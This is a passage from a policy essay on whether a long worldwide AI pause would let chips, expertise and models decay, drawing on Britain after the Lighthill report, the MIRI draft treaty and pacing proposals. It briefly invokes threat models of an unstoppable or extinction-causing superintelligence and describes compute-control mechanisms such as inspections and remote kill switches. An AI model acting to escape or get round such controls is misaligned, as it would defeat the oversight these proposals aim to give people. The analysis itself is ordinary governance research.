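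However, the newcomers started with some advantages. The hedge fund behind DeepSeek had been running large GPU clusters for years. American companies also accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. If that is how they caught up, their speed is weaker evidence that the craft is easy to learn. The commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, thinks the accusation is overstated. Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own design changes, and K3.1 Pro improved again after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. But Moonshot has an obvious interest in that explanation, and a company can use distillation and still have good ideas of its own.

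Who is right may not matter much for a ban. A team restarting AI development after ten years could distil from the surviving models, just as the Chinese companies allegedly did. But the team would lack an active field around it. DeepSeek could read new papers every week, buy current chips and hire people who had recently done similar work, all of which would be harder after a long worldwide halt.

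### Models as a store of expertise

Retired experts forget, and each can teach only a few people at a time. A trained model is a file of numbers, so if the file is undamaged, a copy made after twenty years will behave exactly like the original, and a thousand teams can use it at once. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fit on a large external hard drive. Running it would take at least 14 of Nvidia's H100 chips to hold the parameters in memory. Even if most of today's AI chips failed during a ban, more than enough would remain to run the model.

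Governments could not easily recall a model's parameters after their release. Moonshot released K3's parameters so that other organisations could host and modify the model (Krywko, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*). The parameters do not include the training data or a full account of how Moonshot made the model, but people can ask the model to explain published methods, write training code or look for the cause of a failed training run.

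How useful that would be depends on how well models do AI research, and they are already very good at tasks with checkable answers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models can complete, half the time, tasks that would take a skilled person several working days. The length of task that models can complete at that success rate has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on the coding and optimisation tasks.

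Companies also report that models now help to build their successors. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its staff use such agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that by October, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Part of the rise may come from researchers choosing more suitable tasks. OpenAI's staff also credited its coding agent with helping to produce important ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which goes beyond routine programming.

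A smaller experiment comes closer to what a restarting team would have to do. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a fine-tuning script, which gives a trained model further training. METR randomly gave them one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, and it didn't compare either model with working unaided. Ergo scores about the same as Fable 5 on Raschka's index, so anyone can already download and keep a model of roughly that general ability.

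Models are much weaker at judgement. Kinniment and colleagues also asked them to design evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff considered none of them good enough. The best, from Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was rated "borderline above the bar", according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026). OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' research judgement too, and people there still decide which ideas to pursue and when to scale up a model.

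Performance on real work is also less reliable than the test scores suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures from inside OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents complete 80% of the time. Faisal reports Naam's estimates as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, a small fraction of what the test trend implies. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

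These weaknesses would matter less for a restart than for new research. A team trying to rebuild a model from 2026 would know that the goal was possible, which general methods had worked and roughly what results to expect at each stage. It could check most of its progress against published figures, and models are best at work that can be checked. They are also fairly good at supervising training runs. OpenAI's agents passed 79% of checks on such runs, Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. But the agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models), so a restarting team would still need good engineers.

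### The case that the knowledge would fade

Heninger, who looked for examples of overhang in other technologies, expects algorithmic progress to slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talent move to other industries. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that if regulation destroys such a cluster, the work usually stops instead of moving abroad. His examples include Bell Labs, the American telephone company's research centre, where scientists invented the transistor and the Unix operating system. After an antitrust case broke up the company in the 1980s, the lab's research community fragmented, and Heninger thinks some technologies may never have appeared as a result.

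A ban would probably slow the development of new ideas. AI companies pay for expensive experiments because they expect to sell the results, and without that prospect many researchers would take other jobs. Courses in training large models could also shrink as students chose other fields. Nuclear engineering shrank in this way, and American universities produced only a quarter as many nuclear engineers in 2001 as in 1979. But most of the underlying subjects would survive, since statistics, programming and the management of large computer systems have many other uses.

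But progress can slow a great deal without anyone forgetting the existing methods. Heninger could be right about a dramatic slowdown, and the remaining chips could still become more useful each year, because even slow improvement in methods would make up for the chips that fail. If research stopped completely, the remaining chips would not become more useful, but the existing methods would remain.

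Heninger thinks it is much easier to prevent a technology from being invented than to stop it from spreading, because later users can copy the designs and already know the benefits. He also grants that AI is easier than most technologies to work on remotely and to transmit. Both points suggest that a ban could hold back future AI more effectively than it could eliminate the AI that already exists in 2026.

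A more practical problem is that old training code can stop working as hardware and software change. Programmers write it for particular chips and for particular versions of other people's software. When Google released a new version of its TensorFlow software in 2019, much of the code written for the old version had to be changed before it would run on the new one. DeepSeek wrote some of V3's code in low-level instructions for Nvidia's chips, to get the most out of the ones it could buy. After a ten-year ban, engineers would have to rewrite such parts for whatever chips were then on sale, which could take a team months. Surviving AI models could probably do much of this work, because they could check whether the new code gave nearly the same results as the old.

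Permitted work might not preserve the most important skills. If a ban covered only training, companies would continue to run existing models on huge clusters. Their staff would stay good at repairing hardware and writing fast code, but they would get no practice at training a very large model from scratch. France's nuclear industry similarly lost construction skills while it kept its reactors running. If a ban also covered use, companies with closed models would stop learning from new users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that such feedback will help these companies stay ahead of those with open-weight models. No archive could replace that feedback.

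Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's work on biological weapons also suggests that knowledge can belong to a team more than to its individual members. Five hundred people contributed to Llama 3, and reuniting a few dozen of them after fifteen years would not recreate the organisation. They would have to learn to work together while learning to use unfamiliar machines.

### Britain after the Lighthill report

Britain cut back AI research for almost ten years, and this is the closest thing to a test of what happens to the field's knowledge. The Science Research Council, a government funding body, helped pay for a large AI department at Edinburgh in the 1960s. By the early 1970s, the council worried that the field was not delivering what researchers had promised, so it asked Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician from outside the field, to assess it. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) reports that the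 Edinburgh group was already so divided that the university considered moving part of it to a new department.

Lighthill's 1973 report supported work on automation and on computer models of the brain, but strongly criticised basic research in robotics and language. A later preface to the *Lighthill 1973 Report* describes a "massive loss of confidence" among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. The encyclopedia article *AI winter* calls the result a complete dismantling of AI research in England, but "complete" is too strong, because the article also says that work continued at Essex and Sussex, both in England, as well as at Edinburgh.

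The British government returned to AI after Japan announced an ambitious computing programme. In September 1982, British researchers and officials met to plan a response, and their proposals became part of the Alvey programme, which had £350 million for information technology, including AI. Donald Michie, who had defended the field against Lighthill in a televised debate, had kept a small research unit going at Edinburgh. In 1983 it grew into a new AI laboratory, the Turing Institute, which soon moved to Glasgow.

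Georghiou (2018), one of the Alvey programme's official evaluators, describes its results as mixed in *To every thing there is a season* and stresses training and skills among the lessons for AI policy today. Lost expertise may therefore have held the programme back. But nobody measured how much British researchers had forgotten, and the programme covered so much of computing that it could have disappointed for many other reasons.

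Britain was also free to learn from countries that had continued. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble finding money for his research in Britain and moved to the United States. The field therefore kept his knowledge, and he later helped to revive neural networks. A worldwide ban would leave no country where researchers like him could continue. On the other hand, people resuming AI research after a ban might have programs that could explain the earlier work to them or even repeat it, which British researchers in 1983 did not have for the work of 1973.

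The Lighthill case is therefore good evidence that funding and confidence can collapse for a decade, but weak evidence about whether skills fade. It fails the decision test because the cost of rebuilding apparently did not deter the government from returning to the field.

### What could fade, and how fast

Companies' private knowledge could be lost first. If they deleted their data and records, the loss would be immediate and some of it permanent. But open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, which suggests that the loss would delay a restart by months rather than decades. Teams would break up within a few years, and code would need more repair the longer it sat unused.

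Individual experts would take much longer to disappear, because a researcher who is 32 when a ban begins would be only 52 after twenty years. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 people have run very large training jobs and that each year 15% of those remaining retire, die or fall too far out of practice. About 390 would be left after ten years and 80 after twenty. Eighty is four times the number of people who wrote the OPT paper but far fewer than a modern project employs, so most of a new team would be beginners.

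Newcomers have built advanced AI quickly before. DeepSeek trained V3 within about a year and a half of its founding, though it could learn from an active research field. If a new team had enough chips and could use surviving models to learn and to write much of the code, it might recover the lost expertise in one to three years. That is a guess, but missing knowledge alone would sustain a ban for decades only if the guess were far too low. The loss would be more serious for a project trying to go well beyond the models of 2026, since it would depend on research judgement that models still lack.

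How much knowledge faded under a ban would depend heavily on when the ban began. In 2020 the best language models could barely write a short working program, so a halt then would have left the knowledge mostly in people's heads, and after a long halt their successors might have had to relearn much of it. A halt in December 2026 would leave behind downloadable models that can help train new ones. If the length of the tasks that models can handle keeps doubling every few months, a halt a year or two later would leave even less to relearn.

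## Could an AI pause be designed to let capacity run down, and should it be?

Governments could design an AI pause to run down the industry's capacity, but the most detailed proposal for a worldwide halt would keep AI chips running under inspection and let factories make more. Milder plans would slow development for months at a time while the industry kept growing. Whether a pause should run down capacity depends on how likely that is to prevent a reckless restart, and on how much worse a reckless restart would be than a late one.

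### What the proposals would do to capacity

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to stop anyone from building AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform. That limit is about a third of what DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

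| Part of the base | Rule in the MIRI draft | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Existing chips | Owners declare any group more powerful than 16 H100s and keep it at a monitored site | Most stay in use |
| Chips that inspectors can't monitor reliably | Owners switch them off, and inspectors check that they stay off | Idle but largely intact |
| New chips | Production continues under monitoring, and the coalition may cap yearly output | Depends on the cap |
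| Research | No work on better general training methods, AI chip designs or ways of making AI chips | Progress slows or stops, and some skills fade |
| Published models | People may keep using them, but may not retrain them with more than 10²³ FLOP | They survive |
| Duration | Unlimited | No fixed end |

Only the cap on output could shrink the stock of chips directly, and it is optional. Scher and colleagues intend the cap to allow for replacements and modest expansion, but the coalition could set it lower. If 9% of chips failed each year, as in the earlier calculation, yearly output equal to 9% of the original stock would keep the number steady. With half that output, the stock would fall to about 69% of its original size after ten years and eventually level off at half. The draft also forbids owners from salvaging parts from broken AI chips without permission, which would make it harder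 to keep old machines running.

The research rules could matter more than the chip rules. Progress elsewhere makes a banned technology cheaper to rebuild, and the draft is meant to stop that progress in both chips and AI methods. It would even ban teaching or publishing prohibited research. But the limits on chipmaking would be hard to confine to AI, because the same factories make AI processors and phone chips. The coalition would have to slow improvements in phones as well, or allow better manufacturing processes for phone chips that could later be used for AI.

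Governments would also monitor what work former AI researchers did. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 research staff, and cite the head of an Amazon laboratory who would trust fewer than 150 people to build a leading model if given a huge budget. They suggest paying experts to do other work, citing the Moscow science centre as a precedent. That centre kept many weapons scientists in their old institutes, so a similar scheme for AI could preserve the teams that a ban would otherwise break up.

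*A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes laws and institutions to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, followed by a stable system of international oversight. Researchers would then develop the science needed for transformative AI under human control. At a 9% annual failure rate, only 15% of today's chips would still work after 20 years, and many of today's experts would have retired or lost practice. The last phase would need chips and experts, so a government that followed the plan would have a reason to maintain some of each.

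More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not ask for development to stop or pause now. It also sets no duration and no rules for chips, research or published models. Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague. The industry would keep growing if the government did everything the letter asks, although a later pause might be easier to enforce.

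*How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, defines pacing more specifically as controlling when developers build AI above a chosen level of capability. Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote a related plan, want the path to superintelligence to take perhaps a decade instead of a year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A decade of slow growth would give society time to prepare, but it would also keep the industry in practice.

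Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause both infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) instead outlines a law that would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after building a significantly more capable model before using it to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially, and could block the training or release of models whose safety had not kept up with their abilities. Amodei had considered limiting compute but now prefers these capability thresholds, which would not directly reduce demand for chips, as Parekh (2026) explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. The law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so it would not affect models that people have already downloaded.

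Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks this is far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he calculates that if six more generations of models led to an AI that nobody could stop, the 14-day waits would add only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months.

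Even the longer waits would not make AI development harder to restart. The chips would keep serving customers, and researchers could use the new model for safety and security work. Parekh reports in *AI: Dario's ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical staff into such work, including senior people from the teams that make its models more capable. The company could move them back at any time.

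### Could ordinary institutions hold a long pause?

If ordinary laws can keep a pause in place for decades, governments have less reason to run capacity down. Heninger thinks they can, and his model is American nuclear power. The country started almost no new reactors for decades after 1978. Heninger argues that this happened because regulation gradually made reactors uneconomic, though someone forecasting it in 1978 might have expected a war or a dictatorship to be the cause. The rest of the economy kept growing, and he thinks AI could likewise stall without much harm to the rest of society.

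Heninger also cites climate engineering, where opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even much of the research, and China's arrest of the one researcher known to have produced genetically modified babies. He thinks AI has a convenient weak point, because only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of chipmaking. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* also describes the chip supply chain as a significant source of leverage, but stresses that international restraint would still be hard to achieve.

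Nuclear power is an imperfect model for a worldwide ban. American utilities stopped ordering reactors partly for economic reasons, and South Korea and China kept building them. Heninger's examples come from a search for technologies that people had resisted, so they can't show how often efforts to resist a technology fail. One of them, the ban on biological weapons, failed in the Soviet Union.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, expects an indefinite pause to fail in the long run without a worldwide police state. Research could move to countries with weaker rules, and better methods might eventually let people build advanced AI on a home computer. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, worries that a global government strong enough to enforce such a pause would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny.

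Much of this disagreement is about how long a pause has to last. Barnett grants that gradually tightening regulation within existing institutions might hold AI back for 50 years, but thinks 1,000 years would take something more drastic. Heninger agrees that history offers little evidence about 1,000 years, since most of the global pauses he has found lasted around 50. But he doubts that a police state would last longer than ordinary regulation. Any institution has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping, and he thinks one that people believe in will outlast one that relies on force. On this view, a long ban depends on people continuing to want it, and losing industrial capacity would be a poor substitute for that support.

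AI is harder to restrain than nuclear power. People can copy a model in minutes, unlike a reactor, and whoever uses powerful AI may gain a large economic advantage. Heninger accepts that simple economic models predict such an advantage, but replies that politicians hear similar promises about many technologies and can't tell which are true. That reply is weaker now that AI companies have large revenues.

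Better methods could also force governments to tighten a ban continually. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the training compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year. They calculate that 16 H100s, the most a private owner could keep unmonitored, would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. After four years of progress at that rate, the same chips could produce an equivalent result in about nine days. Inspectors would then have to find much smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. The draft therefore restricts research, though its authors dislike doing so.

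Scrapping chips would do little to offset such fast progress. If governments destroyed 90% of the world's AI chips and nobody replaced them, methods that improved threefold a year would make up for the loss in about two years. If methods improved by only 23% a year, making up for it would take about 11 years. Running down the chips would therefore be much more useful if research had almost stopped, and it can't replace a limit on research.

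The draft also relies on an August 2025 judgement that running existing models did not clearly do much to advance superintelligence. Models now do a substantial part of AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once models do this, governments need to control how companies use them as well as how they train them. A treaty that controlled use would be more intrusive and would remove some of the demand that keeps chip factories busy, so it might run capacity down even if nobody intended that.

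### What losing capacity would protect

The main benefit would be more time to respond to violations. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments decommissioned both existing chips and the industry that makes them, a country that broke the ban might take a decade or more to build what it needed. Other countries could notice and intervene long before it finished.

But that estimate assumes the loss of the chip industry as well as the chips. If the factories that make phone chips were still running, the first new AI chips could arrive within about a year of a decision to resume. To gain a decade, governments would have to close factories that also make chips for phones and ordinary computers, which few would be willing to do.

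Even a year's delay in rebuilding could help a ban survive a change of government. A new president who opposed the ban could have idle data centres running again within weeks. If the chips were gone, the president would have to find money, order new ones and defend the decision while waiting for delivery. Opponents could use that time to fight the decision in court or at an election. A long delay can also give officials an argument against an order they dislike, as happened in the American debate over nuclear testing.

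Lost capacity could also make a treaty's collapse less dangerous. If the United States and China both had large clusters ready, each might rush to train a more powerful model before the other, with little time for safety checks. If both had to rebuild first, they would have time to negotiate. But this benefit would disappear if one of them had secretly kept its chips.

Jonathan Schell's argument that the ability to rebuild nuclear weapons deters cheats is a reason to keep capacity. Such deterrence could work for AI if the main danger were one country gaining a military or economic lead. It would not work if Scher and colleagues are right that a single superintelligence could kill everyone, because another country could not protect itself by building a second one.

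### What it would cost

A ban may turn out to be mistaken, or safety researchers may solve the problem that justified it. The world would then have to wait for AI's benefits while companies rebuilt. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If that prediction is even partly right, many people could die because rebuilding took several years.

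Some people expect a world without advanced AI to go badly. The blogger Scott Alexander has put the chance of death or severe decline over the next century at more than 50% if AI never arrives, and the chance that AI causes human extinction at about 20%. Heninger thinks the first figure is much too high. He expects economic and scientific progress to continue without advanced AI, so in his view less would be lost if a ban could not be lifted quickly.

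Scher and colleagues do not want their ban to last forever. Before lifting it, they would look for an AI safety field with years of success behind it and a consensus that its methods worked. They suggest that a cautious, globally monitored project should then develop AI. That project would need chips and people who could train large models. If the ban had destroyed both, the project would start years after the safety conditions were met.

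A ban could also weaken countries that obeyed it. Amodei argues that well-built AI will probably be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If one country trained a powerful model in secret, others might want comparable models to detect its cyberattacks or design medicines against its biological weapons. Scher and colleagues reply that defence may be too slow or too difficult, especially against biological weapons. Their plan depends heavily on good intelligence to catch a violator early, after which other countries would use sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

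A simple inequality shows what the two sides disagree about. Scrapping capacity is worthwhile if

q × H > p × D

Here p is the chance that lifting the ban will one day be right, and D is the number of extra years rebuilding would then take. The chance that lost capacity prevents a dangerous restart is q, and H is the harm from such a restart, measured in years of AI's benefits. If p is 50% and D is five years, both invented values, scrapping would lose an expected 2.5 years of benefits. If q is 5%, scrapping is worthwhile only if a dangerous restart would do more harm than losing 50 years of benefits.

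In the historical cases, the cost of rebuilding rarely stopped a government that wanted to resume, so q may be low. If q were 0.5%, the harm from a restart would have to exceed 500 years of benefits to justify scrapping the chips. Human extinction would be worse than that by almost any measure, so people who expect it from a restart could still favour scrapping. Scher and colleagues regard even a 10% chance of extinction as unacceptable, but they decided against scrapping because they think inspectors can track chips and check what they are doing. In their view, the extra protection from scrapping is not clearly worth losing the use of existing AI.

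### Designs in between

Governments could mothball chips under inspection, a middle option between destroying the industry and leaving it free to grow. The MIRI draft would require this wherever inspectors couldn't verify how owners were using their chips. Idle chips should wear out slowly, so a later government could use them if it lifted the ban. Like Belgium's halt to dismantling, this would keep the cost of reversing the policy from rising. But it would also let a violator restart the chips quickly. Inspectors might see the machines start up, and other countries would then have to act within weeks or months.

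Mothballing also lets governments decide later whether to scrap capacity, which is useful because they may learn during the ban how dangerous AI is. But the government in office when that becomes clear may want to restart.

The MIRI draft partly addresses this by making countries lose their capacity only if they leave. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable. The remaining members could still agree to resume together. But nobody could easily make the United States or China surrender its data centres. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

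They suggest stronger measures. American and Chinese officials could install switches that let either country permanently shut down the other's clusters. New chips could need regular permission from several countries to keep working, or countries could put important data centres on neutral territory. These measures would make it hard for one country to resume alone, while keeping the option for countries to resume together. But a hacker, or a government in a crisis, might shut down machines that hospitals and businesses relied on.

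Conditions for restarting work could keep a single election from ending a ban. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would both have to agree to relax the rules, and members would review the treaty every three years. OpenAI's leaders have proposed a looser version, with shared limits on AI's abilities that rise only as developers prove their safeguards work. Parekh notes that their essay gives governments no role and includes no means of enforcement, so a company under commercial pressure could decide for itself that its safeguards were good enough.

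A treaty could tie these conditions to the cap on chip production. Members might begin by allowing only enough production to replace worn-out chips, then lower the cap at each review if safety research had made little progress. Capacity would run down gradually, and members could raise the cap again while the factories and their staff remained. This would work only if the limits on research held, since better methods could otherwise outpace the loss of chips.

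Safety research would need an exemption in any of these designs. The MIRI draft lets its technical body approve safety evaluations, including training runs above the usual limit. But researchers who train models to find out why they misbehave also maintain their skill at training models, so a government that protects this work can't avoid keeping some of the people who could restart AI development.
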